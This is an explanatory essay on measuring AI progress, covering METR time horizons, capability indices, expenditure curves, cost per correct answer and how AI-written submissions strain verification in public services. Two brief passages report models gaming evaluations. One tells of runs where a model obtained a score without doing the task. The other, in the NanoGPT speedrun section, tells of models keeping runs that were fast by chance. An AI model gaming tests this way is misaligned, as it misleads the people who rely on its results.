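# Measuring AI progress beyond capability benchmarks: the cost of outputs, the cost of checking them, and trust in institutions

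## What a measure of AI progress measures

Most of the familiar measures of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) come from capability benchmarks. A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems, on which researchers score successive models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly set up to assess the evidence for governments, opens its findings with results from three benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions meant to be hard for general-purpose models, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On GPQA Diamond, a doctoral-level science test, the best models scored 36% in 2023 and now score about 95%. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the top score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.

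Those are large changes, but all of them are in models' test results. It takes other kinds of measures to show what a correct answer costs, or what happens when an office has to judge a large volume of AI-written work.

### From a score to a trend

A test score looks like a property of the model, much as weight is a property of a parcel. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, treats it as an observation that depends on the whole testing arrangement. In simplified form:

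Y = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε

Here Y is the score, θ is the underlying ability that nobody observes directly, and h is the version of the benchmark that turns ability into a score. p is how the testers prompt the model, r is the computing resources they allow it while it answers, j is the judge or grading method, and ε is error. Changing p, r or j can change the score even if the model stays the same.

θ is also harder to define than length. Benchmarks measure abstract qualities for which no definite metric exists, as *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) points out. A software engineer who asks about a model's "mathematical ability" may want to know whether it will be accurate in one application, while a cognitive scientist may want to compare it with human thinking. Psychologists met the same problem with personality tests, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies their term "construct validity" to language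 models, meaning the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure. In a review cited by *The Benchmark Trap*, Bean and colleagues found that more than half of 445 language-model benchmarks relied on a contested definition of the quality being measured or had no definition at all.

Analysts find a trend by plotting the best result at each date and fitting a curve. Percentage scores make awkward trends because they stop at 100, and the leading models are close to that on many tests. Some groups therefore convert scores into a time horizon, which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) defines as the time humans need for the tasks that a model can solve with 50% probability. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates time horizons for hacking tasks using a stricter threshold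 of 80%. In February 2026 the institute estimated that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its staff limited every model to 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write) to keep results comparable over time. Without the cap, models succeed so often that the calculation no longer works. The cap is the r in Costa's equation, and a different cap could have produced a different curve.

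Forecasters extend such a curve until it crosses some threshold and read off the date. Governments have a more pressing use for it because they face what the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls an "evidence dilemma": policymakers need evidence before they act, but by the time they have it, it may be too late. A trend partly solves this by giving them grounds to prepare for a capability that no model has yet shown. AISI gives this as its reason for tracking the rate of progress, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists policy decisions and work with AI developers among the uses of the institute's results. AISI also warns that its exponential curve is an imperfect model and not a prediction, but this warning tends to get lost when people share the chart without the text.

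### Inputs, capability, outputs and outcomes

Benchmarks measure capability, which is one of four things that a measure of AI progress can track. Another is the inputs used to build that capability: computing power, data, engineering talent and the money that buys them. Analysts can count these without testing any model. For example, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the United States held 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025. But inputs are "not capability by themselves", as Costa writes, and it is hard to infer capability from them using public data. Of the 62 AI systems in Costa's audit, only seven had both an estimate of training computing power and a time horizon from METR, the research group whose figures are the most widely used. There was no estimate of training computing power for 19 of the 27 closed systems, those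 whose makers do not release the model itself.

Progress in AI can be measured by the cost of outputs as well as by capability. An output is a finished piece of work, such as a proof, a program or a letter of complaint. A model's benchmark score does not determine what an output costs, because the same model can use a little computation or a lot on an answer, and someone may still have to check the answer before it is useful.

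Outcomes are the resulting changes in work and institutions, and they are the furthest removed from the test. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes a sequence from technology through access, adoption and diffusion to economic outcomes. Access produces no economic value until people build the technology into their work, which takes skills, usable data and changed procedures. The panel compares a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI with Danish data that show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. It concludes that the same technology can produce different outcomes under different institutions. The comparison is loose because the American figure covers only the youngest workers in the most exposed jobs, but it is enough to show that outcomes can't be inferred directly from capability.

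### One claim, from draft to reliance

Generation cost, the first quantity in the chain, is the money and time needed to produce one output. A columnist in Computer Weekly imagined a resident using an AI agent to write an appeal against her council tax band, which she thinks is too high. Council tax is Britain's local property tax, and the bill depends on the band the authorities assign to a home. The columnist put the price of the appeal at "one click and about 12p", a figure meant as an illustration, not taken from an actual bill.

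The time an AI agent saves someone dealing with government matters more than the price of its tokens, so a measure that counted only that price would miss most of the saving. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) sorts the burden of dealing with government into learning costs (finding out the rules and whether one is eligible), compliance costs (forms, legal writing, supporting documents, deadlines) and psychological costs (explaining the case again to each new official). An agent can reduce all three.

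In the simplest economic model, the resident sends the appeal if its expected benefit exceeds the cost of submitting it. Say that a successful appeal is worth £200 and she has a one in ten chance of success, so the appeal is worth £20 to her. If submitting it would take an evening that she values at £40, she drops it. If submitting it costs 12p, she sends it, though her case is no stronger. Schmitz and colleagues grant that individuals seldom reason this way, and that stigma and habit matter a lot, but they find the model often accurate for whole populations. Before the present wave of AI, reports rose by 33% when Boston introduced an app for requesting city services. At this step, one can measure the number of submissions in a period and the share of eligible people who submit.

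A public body can count the appeals it receives and the words in them, but its workload also depends on what staff do with each one. RadicalxChange's *building the canals before the flood* describes a council that received 3,682 submissions, written with the help of AI, in support of a go-kart track that was in danger of losing its lease. They came to 345,000 words, or about 94 each, and the track's operator said staff would need 45 days to read them. At 240 words a minute, one person could read them all in about 24 hours, or three working days. Either the operator exaggerated or the 45 days include other work, such as logging and answering each submission.

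The verification cost of an output is the money and time needed to decide whether it is correct or deserves acceptance. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (Ma, 2026) lists what checking a scientific paper involves, and most of the list also applies to a tax appeal. The official has to identify the letter's claims, evidence and unstated assumptions, then judge whether the evidence supports the claims. Fluent prose does not reduce this work. The Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini made an early, informal version of this point in January 2013, when he said that refuting nonsense takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. He offered no measurement, and his adage covers only nonsense, whereas verification cost also includes checking the appeals that turn out to be right.

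Checking an output doesn't always take more work than producing it. The blog post *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* gives the standard counterexample. Recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, but confirming a proposed answer takes a split second. Some optimisation methods also produce a certificate that proves the solution optimal, so a phone can check what a powerful computer found. The ratio depends on the kind of output. An appeal that rests on a wrong floor area in the official record might take minutes to settle, while one that argues at length from the character of the neighbouring houses could take an afternoon.

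Verification capacity is the number of outputs an institution can check in a period at a stated standard. It equals the staff time available divided by the time each case needs. A hypothetical office with ten caseworkers, each with 120 hours a month for appeals, can decide 600 appeals a month if each takes two hours. If 900 arrive, the backlog grows by 300 every month. If 600 still arrive but longer letters raise the time per appeal to three hours, capacity drops to 400 and the backlog grows by 200 every month. Schmitz and colleagues call both cases agentic flooding, meaning that AI agents strain a service by sharply increasing the number or complexity of requests. They distinguish the two because the remedies differ. A limit on submissions per person would help with the 900 appeals but do little about the long letters. In some lawsuits before German social courts, the letters ran to more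 than 4,000 pages.

According to Ma, a scientific community can keep filtering its literature only while the cost of verifying one paper, multiplied by the number of papers, stays within what its members can collectively manage. It also matters who pays for verification. *NOVA* (2026), a mathematical study of discovery through AI, considers a process in which every candidate result is checked and the costs of generation and verification both count. If each candidate costs £1 to generate and £99 to verify, a laboratory with £1,000 can process ten. Halving the generation cost raises that only to 10.05, because the laboratory also pays for verification. In the council tax appeal, by contrast, the resident pays the 12p and the office pays for the caseworker, so her own costs give her no reason to hold back when the office is at capacity.

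When the public body decides appeals, it can record how many it accepts and how long it takes. With more effort, it can re-examine a sample to find out how many of its decisions were wrong. This error rate deserves more attention than it usually gets, because an institution under pressure can keep up its pace by checking less. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models this temptation. In its model, computing power and accumulated knowledge lower the cost of automating a task, while scarce expertise and the delay before mistakes come to light raise the cost of verifying it, so people use AI's work unverified. A public body can also take the opposite shortcut and reject submissions without checking them. Schmitz and colleagues record authorities that dismissed consultation responses in batches. Either shortcut would make the figures for closed cases look good, so verification capacity has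 to come with a stated standard.

Suppose the office accepts the appeal and lowers the band. The council bills the resident accordingly, and whoever buys the home next year budgets on the new figure, without either of them rereading the letter. Ma observes that anyone who wants to verify a piece of work independently has to repeat the checking, so an institution whose decisions others accept saves them from doing that work many times over. One sense of institutional trust is this readiness to rely on what an institution has accepted. It shows in behaviour, such as how often banks, courts or other agencies ask for fresh proof of something already decided.

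The other sense of trust is the public's confidence in the institution, which pollsters measure with surveys. Schmitz and colleagues warn that backlogs and missed deadlines may worsen people's experience of public services, which earlier research found to be a strong predictor of trust in government. They infer this danger from that research and have not observed it in their own cases. People can also rely on an institution that lacks the public's confidence. A resident who thinks the tax office slow and unfair will still treat her tax band as settled, and specialists may rely completely on a journal that the public has never heard of. No agreed index combines these quantities. Costa sorted 56 sources into 16 ways of measuring AI progress and found none that could replace the rest with a single number.

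## Trends built on a single number: time horizons and capability indices

No single number can replace the other measures of AI progress, but people often quote two kinds as if they could. One is METR's time horizon, which expresses a model's ability in hours of human work. The other is the capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR's chart of time horizons is much better known. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, researchers, engineers and businesspeople post it constantly, often suggesting that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Whether the chart supports this depends on how METR calculates time horizons.

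### How METR builds a time horizon

METR starts by timing professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It asks them to finish as fast as they can. Each task is self-contained and comes with a program that scores the result. METR typically collects about four attempts per task, keeps the times of the successful ones, and combines them with the geometric mean, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. If one person takes 30 minutes and another takes two hours, the task's human time is 60 minutes rather than the ordinary average of 75. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reports that 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite METR adopted in January 2026 had no valid human measurement, and that METR used an expert's estimate for those.

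Next, the staff run each model six times on each of the same tasks. The model works inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools and lets it act over many steps, within a limit on tokens and time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that reviewers look for runs in which the model obtained the score without doing the task, and correct them. Each run counts as a success or a failure. The calculation doesn't include how long the model took or what it cost, though an expenditure curve would show the cost.

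METR then fits an S-shaped curve for each model, predicting its chance of success from the length of the task:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds on a task that takes humans t minutes. α is higher for more capable models, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Because t enters as a logarithm, going from 10 to 20 minutes has the same effect as going from 10 to 20 hours. The left side is zero when p is one half, so the 50% time horizon is 2 to the power α/β. A hypothetical model with α = 4.2 and β = 0.6 has a 50% horizon of 2⁷, or 128 minutes. At 80% success the left side is about 1.39, and the same curve gives a horizon of 26 minutes.

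Finally, METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates, on a scale where every doubling has the same height, and fits a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time. The earlier steps don't use release dates, so the method doesn't force the points into a line. The exponential growth is an empirical finding, and even *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a critical reanalysis by two Berkeley statisticians, does not dispute it.

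### Indices without an outside unit

A time horizon needs a human time for every task. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, does without one and can therefore draw on benchmarks that nobody has ever timed people on. It relies on item-response theory, a set of methods from educational testing that estimate how able the students are and how hard the questions are at the same time, using only the record of who got what right. In Epoch's version the students are models and the questions are whole benchmarks:

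score = σ(a(C − D))

C is the capability of the model, and D is the difficulty of the benchmark. The slope a is larger for benchmarks that separate strong models from weak ones more sharply. The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce the whole table of published scores.

Models can be compared even if they weren't all tested on the same benchmarks. If models A and B were both tested on one benchmark, and B and C on another, then all three can be placed on one scale. An analyst can therefore stop using a benchmark once every new model scores near 100% on it, and still compare the new models with the old ones.

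The drawback is that the resulting number has no meaning outside the index. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, first scored 2.7 on Epoch's scale and then 150 on a later version of it. Both scores are valid, just as 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature, but a reader can't learn from either one what GPT-5 can do. METR's method is also a form of item-response theory, but it anchors its scale to the time tasks take humans, so its results are in minutes and hours.

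### From one hour to 27

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best models had a horizon of about an hour, and the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Both figures are now out of date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated the trend. The doubling times below show how much the estimate depends on the period and the tasks. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals where METR gave them for both suites.

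| Models included | 170-task suite | 228-task suite |
|---|---|---|
| Released from 2019 on | 196 days | 197 days |
| Released from 2023 on | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Released from 2024 on | 109 days | 89 days |

The top row hardly changes, partly because METR reused its old estimates for the three earliest models. In the middle row, the new tasks shortened the doubling time by a fifth. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

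By May 2026 the suite was running out of tasks hard enough for the newest models. METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and it began building harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. A crude check with two points gives a similar figure. Growth from one hour to 27 in the 20 months since March 2025 is about 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. A doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is shorter than the doubling time since 2023 on either suite, but no shorter than METR's earlier estimates for models since 2024. The result is therefore stronger evidence that rapid growth continued than that it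 sped up again.

The update also covered work that a program can't score. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on such tasks too, but from a lower level. In one exercise, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers rate them. The researchers found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying an article in MIT Technology Review. In another exercise, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, by contrast, models usually match or beat the skilled humans it tested.

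A likely reason for the gap is how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, they reward a model for successful attempts. This is easy to do at scale when a computer can check the answer, but hard when success is vague or takes months to show, as it does when someone picks a new research direction. Two exercises are too few to estimate a trend in judgement, let alone a horizon in hours, but they show that a model with a 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks can still fail at a task that METR's researchers do as part of their jobs.

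### Misreadings of the horizon

One of the original paper's main authors, in a list of clarifications for METR, describes the time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that a model can replace with a 50% success rate. The hours measure human working time, so the most common mistake is to think that a model with a 27-hour horizon can work alone for 27 hours. On tasks they complete, AI agents are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write code in one go.

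METR uses "serial" to mean something like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could work on them at once.

A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks near its 50% time horizon. GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. When METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In one way, this is better for users than a 50% chance on every task, because they can confidently delegate the tasks that GPT-5 reliably completes, though they have to learn which those are from something other than the time horizon.

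A company also can't necessarily hand over all work below the horizon, because some jobs are worth automating only at 98% reliability or more, particularly when mistakes are costly and hard to notice. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation either. The METR author points out that a model that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take a person longer to fix.

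A 99% horizon will not be available soon, because measuring it would take around 300 very different tasks in every band of length, with almost no errors in the tasks. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score at most 98%, and the method would put its 99% horizon at zero. METR does publish an 80% horizon, but it is not fully independent of the 50% horizon because both come from the same two-parameter curve. A model that improves on very long tasks can therefore flatten the curve and lower its 80% horizon. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

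### Few long tasks and wide intervals

The reliability of a time horizon estimate depends on the tasks close to that length. The January 2026 suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and the other 26 had estimated lengths. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, this larger suite gave a horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. The top of that interval was about 2.3 times the estimate, an improvement on the old suite, where it was more than four times the estimate.

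The estimates became less certain again as models improved, because a model that solves most of the long tasks leaves few failures from which to locate the point at which it starts to fail. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally and puts more weight on a count of tasks solved. Of the 19 software engineering tasks in the dataset that were longer than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time, including four that it solved reliably.

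Small analytical choices also matter more in this range. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following random noise too closely. The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones.

METR's answer is that nobody should use the measure to rank two new models. Its author calls it pointless to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best, and says errors of a factor of two in each direction have been normal. The data can, however, support a comparison across several orders of magnitude. The intervals give me no reason to doubt that comparison, because even the bottom of the range for Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, is five times the best horizon of March 2025.

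### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Each comes with full instructions and a clear test of success, while an employee usually works from old conversations, half-remembered decisions and a codebase that only colleagues understand. The human testers lack that kind of background and work more slowly than an employee would, so METR suggests reading a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer. The tidiness also helps the models. METR found in its original paper that agents did worse on messier tasks, and later found that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test.

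Better task design can only partly fix this. Any task that a computer can grade can also be used for training, and developers train their models heavily on such tasks. As the METR author explains, a benchmark that didn't overstate models' abilities at all would need more realistic gradable tasks than the AI companies have built for themselves.

The horizon also varies widely between fields. A chess program on a phone is an extreme case. It beats grandmasters who think for hours over a game, so its horizon for chess would be very long, but it couldn't complete any of METR's software tasks. General-purpose models are less uneven. METR found that their horizons for mathematics were close to those for software, while those for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. One estimate put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two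 minutes.

In some fields, time horizons don't work as a measure because the time a task takes humans doesn't predict how difficult it is for models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reports that METR found little correlation between the two in video understanding, and that Mertens and colleagues found little across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. If price tracks the hours an engineer needs, that is hard to reconcile with METR's results, and METR's author admits not knowing why.

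METR replies that other fields where the measure works show similar exponential growth from different starting levels. A critic writing in Transformer doubts that this counts as independent support, because many of the other benchmarks rely on guesses of how long tasks take humans, their tasks are just as artificial, and the leading companies tune their models for all of them. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three metrics but warned that all three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Agreement among such measures makes it less likely that the trend in any one of them is a fluke, but it can't rule out a bias they share.

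Records of real work offer a more independent comparison. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based horizons at 80% success with data that OpenAI and Google released about tasks inside their own companies. METR hadn't measured all the models, so Naam converted their scores on the Epoch index into METR horizons. The converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, the converted horizon was 26.7 hours. This is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which was therefore about 12 minutes.

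Part of this gap comes from the method. The conversion adds error, and an 80% threshold is hard to meet on real work. If a fifth of the requests in a company's records were impossible as stated, no model could get above 80% at any task length. Still, faulty requests would have to be very common to explain a factor of 33, and METR itself expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict. This is a more serious problem for METR's trend, though the comparison covers only four months.

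### A scale with no natural unit

If one model scores 40% on a mathematics test and another scores 60%, the second is probably better at mathematics, but that doesn't make it 50% better, because the scores depend on which questions the examiner chose. To say how much better it is, or whether progress is speeding up, an analyst needs a scale on which equal steps represent equal gains, as they do for temperature. No such scale exists yet for capability.

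The equal steps on an item-response theory scale come from the choice of curve. With the logistic function and a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts as one unit of capability, and so does a rise from 88% to 95%. A different S-shaped function could fit the scores about as well and space the models differently, though their order would barely change.

The time horizon is measured in hours, but hours aren't obviously units of capability. In METR's equation, the logarithm of the horizon equals α/β, so if ability α rises by the same amount every month, the horizon grows exponentially. A straight line on an index and an exponential curve in hours can therefore describe the same models. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, had one of about 12. If hours measured capability directly, those ten weeks would have brought more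 progress than the entire earlier history of AI.

The Berkeley reanalysis tests this on METR's own data, covering 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. The reanalysis instead fits a flexible curve that only has to keep rising. The curve is close to straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where the time a task takes a person barely predicts whether a model will solve it. A model that goes from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to five hours, though both horizons grew tenfold.

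The reanalysis's curve also predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's did, with most of the gain coming from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, and the models of early 2025 had horizons of about an hour, so the flat stretch makes progress in 2023 and 2024 look more dramatic than it was. It matters little for models with horizons of many hours. More surprisingly, when the reanalysis plotted estimated ability directly and rescaled it, the points fell almost exactly on METR's published horizons, closer than the reanalysis's own corrected horizons did, so METR's chart may in effect be an ability index labeled in hours.

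Another option is to measure something more basic. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token of text. Log-perplexity measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models, all tested on the same held-out material from OpenAI's codebase. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. This measure doesn't require human completion times or a pass mark. But nobody knows how much useful ability a given drop in log-perplexity adds, so the sevenfold acceleration doesn't show that useful ability is also improving seven times as fast.

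The same caution applies to a company's own index. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate for AECI, an index that Anthropic uses for its own models. The estimate may well be right, but it shows that capability progress sped up 1.9-fold only if a point on the index represents the same gain in capability at the top as at the bottom. METR thought AI itself had probably driven much of the gain, but it had no decisive evidence of the cause.

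### Why the slope is firmer than the level

METR thinks its human times are probably too long, since its testers know less about each task than a regular employee would. If every correct time were half the recorded one, log₂ t would fall by 1 for every task, each model's curve would move sideways without changing shape, and every horizon would halve. All the points on METR's logarithmic chart would drop by the same distance, so the line through them would keep its slope, and the error in the horizons would not affect the doubling time.

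*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested the effects of a range of such errors on the real data. METR treats each human time as exactly known, whereas this reanalysis allowed for failed attempts, tasks that only a few people tried, and times that were guesses. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed much more. Accounting for failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between testers shifted them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months of progress, and even a tenfold error would equal only about a year.

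An error that grows with task length is more dangerous because it changes the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger testers, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are. The public data can't settle whether this happened. Suppose the recorded times are right for the shortest tasks and 2.5 times too short for the longest, with the error growing steadily in between. Across the ten-thousandfold range of task lengths in METR's original work, the true doubling time would be about 9% shorter than the measured one. Across the smaller range of a recent trend, from 10 minutes to 27 hours, it would be about 15% shorter. An error in the other direction would make the true doubling time longer than measured. Claims about a recent acceleration are therefore more fragile than the long-run trend. METR's author reports that a colleague,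 Tom Cunningham, raised this worry about 2025, since most of the long tasks had no human timings.

The choice of tasks can also change the slope of the trend. When METR changed its tasks in January, its estimated doubling time fell by a fifth. ErnestScribbler's check did not change the tasks, so its figure of under 10% covers errors in the human times but not the effect of task choice. The evidence supports a doubling time of a few months on well-defined software tasks, but not an estimate as exact as 3.6 months.

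*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four different growth curves to the data from the 228-task suite. All four fitted about equally well, but their forecasts differed greatly. Longer tasks might also turn out unusually easy or hard for AI relative to the time they take people, as tasks between 2 and 30 minutes did. There is a respectable argument that the time horizon must eventually grow faster than any exponential, because an AI that could do everything a person can would have an infinite horizon. METR's author notes that changing this assumption in one well-known forecasting model moves the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

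## The price of a given level of performance

An expenditure curve plots the score an agent or person reaches against the money, tokens or time spent, so it shows the cost that a time horizon leaves out. Most measures of the price of performance come from one or two such curves.

ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, from June 2026, reports scores and costs per task for Claude Opus 4.8, which has settings for how long it reasons before it answers. ARC Prize is a foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, a series of puzzles that people can solve without training. On ARC-AGI-1, the oldest of the tests, the model scored 88.0% at $0.67 a task on the lowest setting, 91.5% at $0.91 on the next, and 92.5% at $2.33 on the highest. Moving up from the lowest setting to the next therefore added 3.5 points for an extra 24 cents a task, while moving from there to the highest added one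 point for another $1.42.

### Measures drawn from the curves

A July 2026 note from METR lists the measures that an analyst can derive from the curves of an agent's score, s_A(x), and a person's score, s_H(x), where x is the amount spent. To see how these measures differ, suppose an agent has to spend four times as much to double its score, while a person gains one point for every $100.

| Budget | Agent's score | Person's score |
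|---|---|---|
| $100 | 4 | 1 |
| $400 | 8 | 4 |
| $1,600 | 16 | 16 |
| $6,400 | 32 | 64 |

METR thinks most tasks today look roughly like this, with agents ahead at small budgets and people ahead at large ones.

Most benchmarks report the score at a fixed budget. That is enough when the score levels off early as spending rises, because any reasonable budget then gives about the same score. When the score is still climbing, the result depends on the budget the tester picked. Here the agent wins 4 to 1 at $100 and loses 32 to 64 at $6,400. A tester can instead report the score at the point where it levels off, as METR does for its time horizons, but some scores never level off.

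Spending at fixed score is the amount of money needed to reach a given score. Eight points cost $400 from the agent and $800 from the person. This is the natural measure for following prices over time, but it has no finite value for a model that can't reach the score at any budget. So it can miss the most important kind of progress, when a new model does something that no earlier model could do at any price. McFadyen and colleagues, whom METR quotes, found that newer generations of models had improved mainly in reliability and the range of tasks they could do, and less in efficiency.

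The expenditure horizon is the largest common budget at which the agent still matches or beats the person:

sup{x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)}

In the example, the horizon is $1,600. If the agent beats people at every budget, the curves never cross and there is no finite horizon. If the curves have similar slopes where they cross, a small error in either curve moves the crossing point far.

The horizon also overstates what the agent is worth. At $1,600 a buyer gains nothing by choosing the agent, since a person would reach the same score for the same money. The saving relative to a person is

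max{s_H⁻¹(s_A(x)) − x}

The saving is the largest difference, across agent budgets, between what a person would have charged for the same score and the agent's budget. The difference is greatest at a budget of $400, where the agent does work a person would have charged $800 for, saving $400. METR considers the saving a somewhat better guide to economic value than the horizon, but finds the horizon easier to explain and estimate. The saving can't be calculated when the agent reaches scores that no person can, because there is no human price to compare.

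The ratio of the human cost to the agent's cost at a score both can reach is still a usable measure when agents outscore people at every budget. However, the ratio depends on the score chosen. In the example, it is 4 at four points, 2 at eight points and 1 at 16 points. It is the same at every score only if one curve is a copy of the other stretched along the cost axis. Models already match or beat skilled people on many of METR's coding tasks, so this ratio will probably remain useful there longer than other measures.

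### The expenditure horizon on a real problem

METR (2026) tried the expenditure horizon on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight graphics processors (GPUs). Since May 2024, contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. To draw the human curve, METR asked two prolific contributors how many hours six of their improvements took, and had an AI model estimate the hours for all the others. By these estimates, each 1% gain in speed took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

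METR then let six models work on the March 2026 version of the program, with up to $10,000 and five days for each run. Four of them had horizons between $600 and $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also seemed to make progress, but it disappeared when METR's staff timed their programs again, because training times vary and the models had kept runs that were fast by chance. A price per token would have left out the experiments on GPUs, which made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs.

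The best model, Opus 4.8, made the program about 1.5% faster. That is a small gain compared with the roughly $250,000 of labour that METR thinks people have put into the contest, and the contest's maintainer would have accepted changes that produced only about 60% of the speedup. Some of the other changes worked only because the model had fitted them to the exact target. A user can't get around the horizon by running the agent twice, because the first run has already made the improvements within the agent's reach. METR compares agents to apple pickers who can reach only the lower branches.

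The horizon is very sensitive to the human rate. The horizon of Opus 4.8 would be $120 if people needed only $1,000 for a 1% gain and $14,400 if they needed $10,000, so a tenfold change in the rate changes the horizon 120-fold. The ranking of the models can also change, since GPT-5.5 leads with $160 at the $1,000 rate. METR acknowledges that its rate is uncertain, and two interviews are a thin basis for it. The Decoder adds that the test left out the newest models of mid-2026, such as Claude Opus 5. The exercise shows that the method is feasible, but its dollar figures are weak evidence about current agents.

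### Cost per correct answer

Many tasks have no sliding score, because an answer is either right or wrong. For these, Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, divide the cost of one attempt by the chance that it succeeds:

v(m, p) = C_m(p) / R_m(p)

C is the average cost of one attempt by model m at problem p, and R is the probability that the attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, the model needs 1/R of them on average to get one correct answer, so v is the expected cost of a correct answer. A model that costs $0.50 an attempt and succeeds 25% of the time needs four attempts on average, or $2.00. A model that costs $1.50 an attempt but succeeds 90% of the time needs 1.11, or $1.67, so it is cheaper per correct answer.

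The frontier cost-of-pass is the lowest cost-of-pass available on a problem from any model or qualified person. Suppose the two models succeed on a hard problem 1% and 2% of the time, so their costs per correct answer are $50 and $75. If an expert charges $40, the frontier cost is $40. Including the expert keeps the figure finite even when every model fails.

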